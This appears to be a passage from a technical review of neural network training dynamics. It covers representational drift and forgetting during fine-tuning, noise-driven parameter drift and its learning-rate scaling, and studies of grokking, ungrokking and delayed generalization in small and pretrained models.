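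The relearning results were harder to interpret. Between the two changes, the model relearned deleted rules above the lowest level much faster than a new model could learn them. At the latest checkpoint, this advantage remained only for the top level. But relearning had already slowed while a linear probe could still read the symbols almost perfectly from deleted pairs. Further training had made the deleted rules less and less probable, which took more steps to undo. Slow relearning therefore does not prove that a representation is gone, which also limits what the revival tests of Jain and colleagues can show. Luo and colleagues ran the relearning test with only one random seed.

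The experiment did not involve extracting circuits, so it does not directly show reorganization. A representation can deteriorate without other heads taking over its function. The result does show that a mechanism can survive when its output is suppressed and still disappear later.

### Why the two changes scale differently

Luo and colleagues attribute the fast change to a steady gradient and the slow one to noise. Each batch is a random sample, so its gradient differs from the average gradient over all the data. Even when the average gradient is near zero, these differences keep moving the parameters.

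Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at each step. Write step $i$ as $\eta s_i$, where $s_i$ is either +1 or −1. If a steady gradient always pushes the parameter the same way, its displacement after $t$ steps is

$$\eta\,(1+1+\dots+1)=\eta t.$$

If the signs are random and independent, the average displacement is zero. Each step contributes $\eta^2$ to the variance, which gives $\eta^2t$ in total, so the typical distance is

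$$\sqrt{\eta^2t}=\eta\sqrt t.$$

The number of steps needed to travel a given distance $D$ is therefore

$$t_{\text{steady}}=\frac{D}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{noise}}=\left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that suppression takes 100 steps and drift takes 100,000. If the learning rate triples, suppression takes 100/3, or about 33 steps, and drift takes 100,000/9, or about 11,000. This greatly shortens the period in which the model no longer shows a behavior but still represents what the behavior requires. If the learning rate falls to a third instead, suppression takes 300 steps and drift takes 900,000.

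Luo and colleagues tested this with learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. Multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate made the suppression curves coincide, while multiplying it by the square of the learning rate made the representation curves coincide. Late in training, the distance from the pretrained parameters also grew roughly as $\sqrt t$, as the noise explanation predicts.

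Another possible explanation is that the model suppresses the deleted rules more and more strongly, which destroys their representations. To test this, the researchers changed the loss so that it ignored any wrong token whose logit was at least 8 below the highest, meaning the token was at most about 1/3000 as likely as the top one. The model then stopped suppressing the deleted rules further, but $q^R$ fell along the same curve as before, so continued suppression was not the cause.

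The steady-gradient account of the fast change is less complete. Luo and colleagues argue that the first gradient is weaker for higher-level rules because a high-level symbol correlates less strongly with any single token. With three pairs left per symbol, this predicts that each level takes $\sqrt3$, or about 1.7, times as long as the one below, and the experiments matched that prediction. But the argument assumes fixed features. When the researchers trained the linear approximation of the model, it matched the real timing only at the lowest level and learned the higher levels too slowly. So even the fast stage was not purely kernel behavior, although $q^R$ barely changed.

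### Is the slow change random?

Noise can produce directed movement. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, analyzed stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows each batch's gradient without Adam's rescaling. For a very small learning rate $\eta$, their theory predicts that the parameters first reach a set of solutions with minimal loss, in a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, and then move along that set over a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta^2$.

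*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) separates the movement in this second phase into a random part and a systematic part. The systematic part moves the parameters towards flatter solutions, where small parameter changes raise the loss less. SGD and Adam can end up at different solutions because they favor different kinds of flatness.

Both parts act over a time proportional to $1/\eta^2$, so the learning-rate test cannot distinguish them. The distance the parameters travel is more informative, because it would grow in proportion to $t$ if they moved systematically at a constant speed. Luo and colleagues found that it grew roughly as $\sqrt t$. Most of the late movement in their models therefore looks random, though a small systematic part could still matter for particular representations.

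The $1/\eta^2$ rule also depends on the optimizer and the model. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, studied a network that computes $WUx$, where $Ux$ is the internal representation of the input $x$. For any rotation $Q$,

$$(WQ)(Q^{-1}U)x = WUx.$$

The network can therefore rotate its internal representation without changing its output, and no gradient corrects the rotation. For random inputs with $n$ dimensions and a penalty of strength $\gamma$ on large weights, they calculated the rate of drift under SGD as

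$$\frac{1}{16}\,\frac{\eta^3\gamma^4}{1-\gamma}\,(n-1)(n+2).$$

The drift rate grows with the cube of the learning rate because the noise works in two stages. It must first push the parameters slightly away from the best solutions, since a batch gradient has a component that rotates the representation only after this displacement. Tripling the learning rate would make this drift 27 times as fast, compared with nine times in the experiments of Luo and colleagues.

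With real facts, some of the slow movement may come from interference between similar items. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tracks the representations of entities left out of the training data over 100 epochs of fine-tuning. The representations moved both from their original positions and relative to one another. The paper interprets this as localized interference, because uniform drift would have moved them all together.

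### Weight decay and a pull towards the pretrained model

Weight decay steadily pushes the parameters towards zero, so it does not follow the rule for noise. Its effect builds up over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay strength. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay strength of 0.1, this takes about 100,000 steps.

Luo and colleagues found that weight decay could make the representations disappear sooner. If $1/(\eta\lambda)$ was shorter than the time noise needed to erase them, they disappeared after about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. Weaker decay made little difference because noise erased them first. The early suppression of deleted rules happened at the same time in every case.

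They also tried pulling the parameters towards their pretrained values $\theta_0$ at each step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\lambda(\theta_0-\theta).$$

A weak pull delayed the loss of representations, and a strong one prevented it for the whole run, though the model still stopped generating deleted rules. The pull's effect on the representations is some of the best evidence that duration alone does not determine when an old mechanism disappears, because two runs with the same data, learning rate and number of updates can differ in whether they keep the old representations.

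### From the grammar to French and Python

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with natural language. They trained a transformer with about 34 million parameters on text that mixed English and French, then continued training on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before the 100th update. After about 100 updates, its representations of normal French sentences became more similar to those of the same sentences with their words shuffled, which suggests it was losing the ability to process French.

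Tests of relearning and context supported this timing. A model taken from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately when training on both languages resumed. Models taken from step 1,000 or later took nearly as long to relearn French as a model that had never seen it took to learn it. Coherent French context also stopped helping the model predict French text. The researchers found similar results when they removed English instead, and when they replaced French with Turkish.

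The pretrained mechanisms lasted only a short time here. One hundred updates covered about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the pretraining run. By comparison, the first epoch of the IOI experiment by Chhabra and colleagues took 636 updates. The pretrained mechanisms in a small model can therefore deteriorate during a fine-tuning run that would be considered brief in other studies.

It is also unclear whether noise caused this deterioration. The learning rate was 0.00006, so after 100 updates a random walk would have moved a parameter by only about 0.0006, whereas a steady gradient could have moved it by up to 0.006. Weight decay was not necessary, because models trained without it behaved the same way. The bilingual results show a delay between the two kinds of forgetting. Luo and colleagues tested the dependence on learning rate only in the grammar models, so there is no evidence that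 the bilingual delay follows the $1/\eta^2$ rule.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the code model Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on Python files that used only one style of indentation or one way of formatting strings. The runs lasted 30,000 updates, about one pass over the data. They report a similar separation of timescales only "in limited cases".

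They also limit their conclusions to fine-tuning on a narrower version of the original data, and they did not study reinforcement learning. When they instead replaced the rules at one level with random new ones, the model lost some predictive ability and then relearned the grammar in stages. Changing a lower level meant relearning more of the hierarchy and took longer.

### Drift in an ability that the model still needs

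The term representational drift comes from neuroscience, where it means that the set of neurons carrying a representation changes over days or weeks while the animal's behavior stays the same. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, looked for the same pattern in OpenCoder-1.5B during pretraining on two trillion tokens at a constant learning rate.

Wilam tracked 169 elements of Python, such as the keyword "for" and the function "len". The carriers for each element were the 5% of MLP neurons that responded most strongly to it relative to the same word in another role, such as inside a comment. For 16 of these elements, the grammar constrains what comes next, so Wilam could measure how well the model had learned them. The model had stopped improving at most of those positions after the first 4% of the run.

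The carriers kept changing throughout training, although Wilam had predicted that most sets of carriers would settle. At a single checkpoint, the carriers found with two different sets of test prompts differed by about 16%. Even near the end of training, the share that changed over 20,000–30,000 steps was about 30 percentage points higher than that. To check that the method could detect settling, Wilam added artificial settling points to the data, and the method found over 99% of the abrupt ones.

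The model also came to depend more on its current carriers. At 4 billion tokens, removing them raised the loss by 0.06 more than removing random neurons did. This difference grew to 0.25 at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end of the run. But by the end, removing the neurons that had been carriers at 84 billion tokens did not have a clearly larger effect than removing random neurons. Other neurons had replaced them, which is reorganization even though the outputs barely changed.

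Neurons later returned after 57% of their departures from a set, while only 17% of comparable neurons outside the set later joined it. Wilam describes a lasting pool of suitable neurons, of which the model uses a changing sample. These sets are much larger than most circuits, and Wilam selected their neurons by activity, so many of them may contribute little. The results also come from one model and artificial test prompts.

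Random movement explains only part of this pattern. Over 20,000–30,000 steps, the weights in the one layer Wilam examined moved 65% as far as a free random walk would early in training, but only 30% as far later on, as successive steps increasingly cancelled each other. Carriers for common elements also did not change more slowly than those for rare ones, although Pashakhanloo and Koulakov found that they did in a simpler network. If large models generally behave like this, the $\sqrt t$ rule would overestimate how far they drift in very long runs.

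OpenCoder kept its abilities while the neurons behind them changed, whereas the grammar models lost theirs. This is probably because OpenCoder's training data still included Python, so the gradient corrected any change that made its predictions worse. The grammar models' data no longer included the deleted rules, so nothing corrected the damage to the models' knowledge of them. Drift may therefore move an ability to different neurons as long as the training data still require it, and erode it otherwise.

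### How drift differs from grokking

Drift and grokking can both begin after a model has fitted its training data, and neither is necessarily visible in the training loss. Grokking improves a model's answers to new examples, whereas drift in the grammar experiments made the model lose structure it had learned in pretraining.

The causes also differ. Luo and colleagues attribute drift to random updates that accumulate in directions the training data do not constrain, so it can occur even when there is no better solution for training to find. The resulting change is gradual, but it can look more abrupt because they saved checkpoints at logarithmic intervals. On a logarithmic axis, a decline between steps 100,000 and 1,000,000 takes up as much space as one between steps 10 and 100, although it lasts 10,000 times as long.

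## Grokking in models trained from scratch

The idea of late reorganization comes from grokking, but small networks needed enough examples and usually some pressure against memorization, as well as long training, to grok. One leading explanation of grokking predicts that further training on a small dataset can dismantle a general circuit, whereas the hypothesis predicts that small datasets leave circuits in place.

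### Division modulo 97

Power and colleagues discovered grokking in 2022 with transformers of about 400,000 parameters, far smaller than today's language models. They used tables of equations such as $x / y = z$ modulo 97, where counting starts again at 0 after 96. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations.

The best-known run in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" (Power et al., 2022) trained a transformer on half of a modular division table and tested it on the other half. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level.

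Smaller training sets made the delay longer. On a task about reordering five objects, when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes the median time five to eight times as long ($1.4^5 \approx 5.4$ and $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$). With larger training sets, test accuracy followed training accuracy more closely. On one complicated formula, the network never generalized within 100,000 steps, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

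Weight decay helped more than any other setting tested, and more than halved the data needed compared with most of the alternatives. But the best-known run used no weight decay, which is a problem for any theory of grokking that requires it.

### A circuit that forms before the jump

Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The trained network places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. For inputs $a$ and $b$ and a frequency $w = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number, it works in three steps:

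1. The embedding converts the inputs into $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$, using identities such as $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$.
3. The output matrices give each possible answer $c$ a logit proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113.

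With a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer would score $\cos(2\pi/113) \approx 0.998$, which barely separates them. The network therefore adds up waves at five frequencies, which all peak together only at the right answer. When the researchers kept only these five frequencies in the output, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the predictions worse.

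Because they knew the algorithm, they could track it during training. They measured how well the network performed using only the five frequencies, and how well it performed on the training data with those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 steps, the network memorized its training data without using these frequencies. From step 1,400 to step 9,400, it gradually shifted from memorization to the new circuit on the training data, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. From step 9,400 to step 14,000, weight decay removed what remained of the memorized solution, and test loss suddenly dropped.

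Replacing a memorized table with a trigonometric method is a change of algorithm, so it would count as reorganization if it happened to a pretrained circuit. But only the test performance changed suddenly, and using that change to date the new circuit would place it thousands of steps too late.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks trained on the same task can learn different circuits when the hyperparameters change. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies a network learns to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which training amplifies favorable parts of the random starting parameters. Fine-tuning starts from very different parameters, so it may not lead to the same kind of circuit.

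### Why memorizing more examples costs more

Why would a network abandon a memorized solution that already gives the right training answers? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that memorization becomes the more expensive solution as the dataset grows. They start from the two terms that training minimizes:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

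The first term keeps falling as the logits of correct answers grow, even after every answer is right. Larger logits usually need larger parameters, and the second term penalizes these through the parameter norm $\lVert\theta\rVert$, a measure of their overall size. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small norm. When two circuits both fit the training data, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

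Suppose a network has fitted 1,000 examples and a researcher adds one more. If the network uses the general rule, it already gets the new example right, so its parameters don't need to change. The rule therefore needs no larger parameters for 10,000 examples than for 1,000. A network that has memorized its answers will almost certainly get the new example wrong, because the stored answers contain no information about it. To store another answer, it needs either larger parameters or smaller logits on the other examples. The parameter size it needs to maintain the same logits therefore grows with almost every unique example, but not when an old example is repeated.

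A simple model shows where the two costs cross. Suppose that, for logits of a given size, the general rule needs a squared norm of $G$ and memorization needs $m$ per example. For a dataset of $D$ examples, memorization costs $mD$, and the two are equal at

$$D_{\text{crit}} = \frac{G}{m}.$$

If $G$ is 600 and $m$ is 0.5, the critical dataset size is 1,200 examples. The resources memorization actually requires need not grow linearly with dataset size, as long as they eventually exceed those the rule requires.

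Varma and colleagues measured the norm needed for a given logit in networks trained on addition modulo 113. This norm rose with dataset size in networks trained on random answers, which can only be memorized, but did not depend on dataset size in networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric algorithm. In both groups, the norm varied considerably between random seeds.

Efficiency explains why the network switches to the general circuit, but the switch is delayed only if that circuit also forms more slowly than the memorized one. In a simulation with two fixed lookup tables whose strengths the model could adjust, test loss fell late only if the general table was both more efficient and slower to learn. If the model learned both tables equally fast, there was no delay, and if the general table was less efficient, test loss never fell. Why general circuits form more slowly in real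 networks is still an open question.

### Ungrokking on a smaller dataset

If memorization is more efficient below the critical size, a network that has already grokked should return to memorizing when it trains on too few examples. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They tested it by training networks on the full addition table until they generalized perfectly, then continuing on a small part of it. As they shrank that part, final test accuracy dropped sharply from near perfect to near zero around the critical size. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference. The theory predicts this because stronger decay penalizes both circuits.

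Among the early grokking experiments, this experiment is the closest to fine-tuning, because a network with a working circuit continues training on a narrower dataset. Dataset size has the opposite effect from the one hypothesized, since the small dataset leads the network to replace its circuit and a larger one protects it. The researchers only removed examples and added no contradictory ones. The replacement still takes time, so the old circuit could survive a short run.

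Grokking can take extremely long when the training set is just above the critical size. The researchers trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, or 12–16% of the table. At least six had clearly generalized only partially by the end of training, including one whose test accuracy settled at 83%. Others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. In a shorter run, these networks could easily look as if they would never generalize.

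The main weakness of this theory is that it relies on weight decay, yet some networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself also favors efficient circuits, so weight decay only speeds up the switch. They also point out that the sharp jump requires a gap between one group of circuits that is inefficient but learned quickly and another that is efficient but learned slowly. A language model relies on many circuits that vary widely in efficiency and learning speed, so its transitions may be less abrupt.

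### Too few examples to determine the rule

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, give a different reason for a critical dataset size. Their simplest network adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the sum to a decoder, which produces the answer. Suppose the training set contains both $6+8=14$ and $5+9=14$. If the decoder never gives the same answer to two different inputs, the embeddings must satisfy

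$$E_6 + E_8 = E_5 + E_9.$$

Each pair of training sums with the same answer constrains the embeddings of the numbers involved. If there are too few constraints, many irregular arrangements fit the training data equally well. Enough constraints force the embeddings to be evenly spaced along a line, and the network can then answer sums it has never seen. For the numbers 0 to 9, this change happened when the training set contained about 40% of the 55 possible sums, or 22 examples.

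The theory also predicts how long the network takes to find the regular arrangement. The number of steps is proportional to $1/(\eta\mu)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate of the embeddings and $\mu$ measures how strongly the constraints correct the most persistent irregularity. As the dataset shrinks towards the critical size, $\mu$ approaches zero and the predicted time grows without limit. Below that size, longer training doesn't help. Real networks followed this trend, but their times didn't match the predictions exactly.

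The two critical dataset sizes have different causes. In Varma and colleagues' theory, a small dataset can be consistent with the general rule, but memorizing it takes a smaller parameter norm than learning the rule. In Liu and colleagues' theory, a small dataset doesn't contain enough information to determine the rule.

Liu and colleagues also attribute the delay to poor tuning. With enough dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the transformer generalized in under 1,000 steps, without the delay. Conversely, *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules. Delayed generalization therefore depends on particular training conditions, and long training does not always lead to it.

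### A late exit from the kernel regime

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network that grokked modular arithmetic under plain gradient descent without weight decay. Its parameter norm rose during training, so a gradual fall in the norm can't be the general cause of grokking.

One explanation for grokking is that the network starts in the kernel regime, where it fits the training data using almost unchanged features, and only later learns features that suit the task. This has been studied in a network learning a quadratic function that depends on one direction in a $D$-dimensional input. The network needs on the order of $D^2$ examples to generalize with its initial features, but only about $D$ with learned features. For $D = 100$, this means that with roughly 100 to 10,000 examples, the network can generalize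 only by changing its features, and it groks if it does so late.

To control the delay, the researchers multiplied the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny parameter changes are enough to fit the data, so the features stay fixed for longer. A small constant forces the network to change its features early. Lowering the constant eliminated the delay in the kind of transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

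This account predicts that if the pretrained features already suit the new task, a fine-tuned model should generalize immediately and is unlikely to learn different features later. Late change is more likely when the pretrained features suit the task poorly. Kumar and colleagues don't predict exactly how many examples or steps the transition needs.

The kernel and weight-decay explanations can be combined. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase in which the network reaches the kernel solution, followed by a slow phase in which it keeps fitting the data while moving towards a solution with a smaller parameter norm. Weight decay can start or speed up the slow phase. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of the parameter norm as unclear.

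### How long the delay lasts

More recent studies have measured the grokking delay in small networks with weight decay. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derives a delay proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay strength. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) finds that networks trained on the same task with the same decay strength grok at nearly the same parameter norm. At one decay strength, that norm stayed between 48.7 and 49.1 across a tenfold range of learning rates, while the time to grok varied sevenfold.

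*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits a formula to 297 runs that grokked:

$$T \propto D^{-2.04}\,\lambda^{-0.64}\,\eta^{-0.50}\,H^{-0.27}.$$

Here $D$ is the fraction of the data used for training and $H$ is the network's width. Doubling $D$ cuts the time by about three quarters, while doubling the decay strength cuts it by about a third. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time.

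The two rules give very different predictions when the settings change a lot. The network of Nanda and colleagues generalized after about 10,000 updates, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1. The long IOI run of Chhabra and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times lower and a tenth of the decay strength. If nothing else mattered, grokking would take 10 million updates under the first rule and about 440,000 under the fitted formula. The IOI run ended after 63,600 updates, fewer than either prediction. These predictions are only illustrations, because neither rule comes from pretrained language models.

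### Delays in models without circuits

Delayed generalization can also occur in models that have no circuit to reorganize. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, a statistical method that makes predictions from the similarity between data points.

Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, traced grokking in a classifier that only computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Late in training, the few examples closest to the boundary between the classes determine where the constant settles. The constant moves toward that value in smaller and smaller steps, so test accuracy can lag far behind training accuracy. A late rise in test accuracy during fine-tuning would therefore not be enough to show that a circuit had changed.

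### Looking for grokking in pretraining

The usual definition of grokking doesn't carry over directly to language-model pretraining because the model sees most of its text only about once. Three recent studies have therefore each replaced the usual training and test sets in a different way.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a seven-billion-parameter model in which each layer sends a token to a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. They counted a pretraining sample as memorized once its loss was low and stayed stable until the end of the run. To test each checkpoint, they briefly tuned it with LoRA to follow instructions and measured its accuracy on benchmarks in mathematics, code and other subjects. They then matched groups of pretraining samples with similar benchmark questions.

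Benchmark accuracy rose after the loss on the matching samples had settled, and the delay was longer for samples the model memorized later. The paper calls this local grokking because it happens at different times for different data. Once the loss had settled, different samples also increasingly used the same experts, except in the last layer. This suggests the model kept changing which components it used, but the study tracked which experts were active and did not test how much each contributed.

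The comparison with classic grokking is loose. A sample's loss can become low before the model has seen the sample, so "memorized" doesn't mean the model stored it. The researchers also grouped benchmark questions by when the answers became consistently correct, which makes a sharp rise within each group likely. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* adds that the LoRA tuning makes it unclear how much of the effect comes from pretraining.

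That study looks for delayed generalization in grammar instead. It trains models with 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and tests whether they prefer correct sentences, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch", to incorrect ones, such as "Raymond is selling this sketches". The study assigns an example to the training side if its key phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", appears word for word in the text used during those steps, and to the test side otherwise.

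In the 60-million-parameter model, accuracy on the test split reached 80% between 100 and 900 steps later than accuracy on the training split, across five kinds of grammar. Random splits of the same size did not reproduce these delays. But phrases that appear in the training text may also contain more common words, which would make them easier, and random splits don't control for that. The study also dropped a sixth kind of grammar that showed no delay. Attention to the relevant earlier word increased in a few heads around the transition, which is some evidence of internal change. But the model was still learning quickly and had not fitted its training text, whereas in classic grokking it would have.

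Li and Sreedhar (2026) found a change in the opposite direction in *Natural Ungrokking*. They trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether the model continued "Sue cried because" with "she", although "he" was more common in the text overall. The test sentences came from templates with no matching training set. As a control, they used sentences such as "Tom cried because", where the more common pronoun agrees with the name.

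In one run, the model followed the name in 94% of cases by step 925 but almost never by step 3,500, though it still got the control sentences right. A more common pattern had displaced the rule of following the name, even though the training data had not changed. This differs from the ungrokking experiments of Varma and colleagues, where the model reverted to memorization after they shrank the dataset.

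Whether the rule survives appears to depend on how often the text supports it. The model kept the rule in all nine runs on simple children's stories, where supporting examples are common, and in none of the runs on web text. These datasets differ in many ways, so the researchers also edited the stories. When they changed every relevant "she" after a girl's name to "he", the rule failed in all three runs. But the model still lost the rule on web text when they added supporting examples, even at three times the frequency found in the stories.

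In the runs that kept the rule, a single attention head in the last layer accounted for most of the preference for "she", while the runs that lost it had no dominant head. This exploratory analysis suggests that the mechanism differed between the two groups. The same rise and fall appeared in the smaller Pythia models but had disappeared by 410 million parameters, so larger models may be less vulnerable.

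### Conditions for grokking during fine-tuning

For a fine-tuned model to repeat what happened in the small networks, five conditions would have to hold:

1. The model has fitted its training data. If training accuracy is still rising, better performance on new examples may just be ordinary learning.
2. A general solution exists that costs less than the one the model is using. A pretrained circuit may already be that solution, in which case the model has nothing cheaper to move to.
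3. Something pushes the model towards the cheaper solution. Weight decay is the usual cause, though grokking can occur without it.
4. The dataset has enough unique examples to determine the rule and make memorization expensive, but not so many that the model generalizes at once. Repeating the same examples doesn't help it meet this condition.
5. The run has enough steps for its learning rate and decay strength.

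## Delayed generalization when training starts from a pretrained model

Some language models keep getting better at new problems after they have fitted their fine-tuning data, but in the best-documented cases nobody has shown that a circuit changed at the same time. Long delays between fitting the data and generalizing should be rarer in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, because a pretrained model already has useful features and fine-tuning runs are short and use weak weight decay.

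### Why fine-tuning leaves less room for a delay

Under the strict definition of grokking in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), training accuracy must reach 100% long before test accuracy reaches a similar level. A model that learns to answer training and test questions at the same time is not grokking, even if this happens late in training.

Varma and colleagues theorize that generalization is delayed because the general circuit forms slowly. If they are right, there should be no delay when pretraining has already produced that circuit.

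Runs that grok also tend to give weight decay far more time to act. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) trained a GPT-2-style model from scratch on questions that require combining several facts, for up to about 300,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a decay strength of 1. At a constant learning rate, a weight that receives no gradient for $T$ steps keeps a fraction of its size equal to

$$e^{-\eta\lambda T}.$$

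The exponent $\eta\lambda T$ is 15 for that run, so the weight would shrink to less than a millionth of its original size. In the 100-epoch IOI run of Chhabra and colleagues, the exponent is 0.064, so the weight would shrink by only about 6%. Weak decay doesn't rule out grokking, though. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) mathematically analyzes a case with no decay.

### Embeddings that remove the delay

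Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, tested whether useful features shorten the delay. They trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113 and changed only the numbers' embeddings:

- With sines and cosines of the kind that the finished algorithm uses, the network fitted the training data and generalized at the same time.
- With binary digits, it generalized gradually.
- With arbitrary symbols, it grokked.
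- With vectors from an OpenAI text-embedding model, it also grokked.

The last case is most relevant to fine-tuning. The OpenAI vectors contain general information about integers, but generalization on this task was still delayed. The rest of the network started from random parameters, though, whereas fine-tuning starts with every layer pretrained.

Xu and colleagues then developed GrokTransfer, which takes suitable embeddings from a smaller network trained on the same task. If $E_W$ is the smaller network's embedding matrix, the larger network starts with

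$$E_T = AB, \qquad A = E_W,$$

where $B$ is random and training can change both $A$ and $B$. In one test, the researchers took the embeddings from a small network when it had reached only 30% test accuracy and gave them to an eight-layer transformer. The transformer generalized with little delay. Total computing time, including the small network's training, fell from 393 seconds to 74.

They also proved that partly correct features can be enough to avoid the delay, using an artificial task in which two of each example's many thousands of input values determine its label. In one experiment, a network trained in the usual way fitted its 400 examples by epoch 5 but began to generalize only around epoch 80. A network with three neurons can't exceed 75% accuracy on this task, but it learns which input values matter. Under certain assumptions about the noise and the starting parameters, a larger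 network that starts with the three-neuron network's features fits the data and generalizes almost perfectly after one step of gradient descent.

GrokTransfer moves much of the delay to the small network, which takes little compute to train. When Xu and colleagues took embeddings from earlier in that network's training, the larger network did worse, and they conclude that the small network has to grok first. A pretrained language model's features come from other data and may suit the new task less well.

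*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) studies a task about combining permutations of five objects, where a 16-dimensional subspace contains the features that the solution needs. Restricting the network to this subspace removed the delay before generalization in all ten runs. Starting with embeddings closer to the subspace could shorten the delay more than a hundredfold, while moving them towards a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Pretraining should therefore shorten the delay only to the extent that its features match the new task.

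### A grokked circuit meets new facts

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, asked whether a model that has grokked learns new facts more easily. They trained models on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities, along with questions that combine two facts. For example, answering "When was Barack's wife born?" requires combining the fact that Barack's wife is Michelle with the fact that Michelle was born in 1964. Michelle is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that connects the two facts.

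He and colleagues call this stage pretraining, but their models did not start from the weights of a pretrained language model. The models also reuse the same parameters in different layers, which lets them look up a stored fact at either step of the question. Standard transformers do poorly on this task because a fact stored in an early layer isn't available to later ones. The results may therefore not apply to ordinary language models.

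The models saw every fact on its own, but the two-step training questions left out 2,000 of them. The test questions combined these held-out facts. The models fitted their training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the correct bridge entity became readable from the middle layers on test questions. Test accuracy stabilized only after a million steps.

On questions made from the other 38,000 facts, models used the same path through the bridge entity whether or not they had grokked. He et al. conclude that grokking brings more facts into an existing path and does not create a new way of reasoning. This is closer to reuse than to reorganization, because only the path's inputs change. When the researchers added training questions that combined each held-out fact with a familiar one, the models reached the same solution within 300,000 steps, so more varied examples could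 remove most of the delay.

A late jump in accuracy did not always mean that this path had formed. When the extra questions used held-out facts only in the second step, test accuracy still rose late, but the model did not reach its answers through the bridge entity. He and colleagues call this "fake grokking".

They then fine-tuned the models on 2,000 new facts, mixed with 8,000 old facts and questions that combined the old ones. Models with the expected path could often use a new fact immediately in the first step of a question. If the new fact belonged in the second step, they found the bridge entity but not the answer. They needed either another grokking phase or many more examples to use such facts reliably. The models that had grokked without the expected path memorized the new facts but could not combine them with old ones.

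Part of the delay can therefore remain even when a circuit already exists. This evidence comes from decoding the middle layers, which shows what information they contain but not which components produce the answer.

### A late jump in a tiny pretrained model

Reports of grokking in language models often concern models trained from scratch. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes sudden gains in multi-step reasoning as a finding about large language models, and cites *Grokking in the Wild* among other studies. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) also trained their models from scratch, and found that the data needed grew exponentially with the number of reasoning steps.

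Ootani (2026) gives a more direct example in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, fine-tuning a pretrained transformer with only 11,856 parameters on modular arithmetic. On addition modulo 10, accuracy on held-out sums stayed near chance and then rose sharply between epochs 320 and 760, depending on the random seed. The task has only 100 possible sums, so with batches of 16 the rise took at most about 5,300 updates to appear.

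This does not meet the strict definition, because the training loss also stayed at the level of guessing until shortly before the jump. During the rise, training accuracy exceeded held-out accuracy by at most a few tenths. The model started learning late, but it did not spend long memorizing before it generalized. Ootani counts a run as grokking if held-out accuracy ever reaches 70%, even if the model did not fit its training data first.

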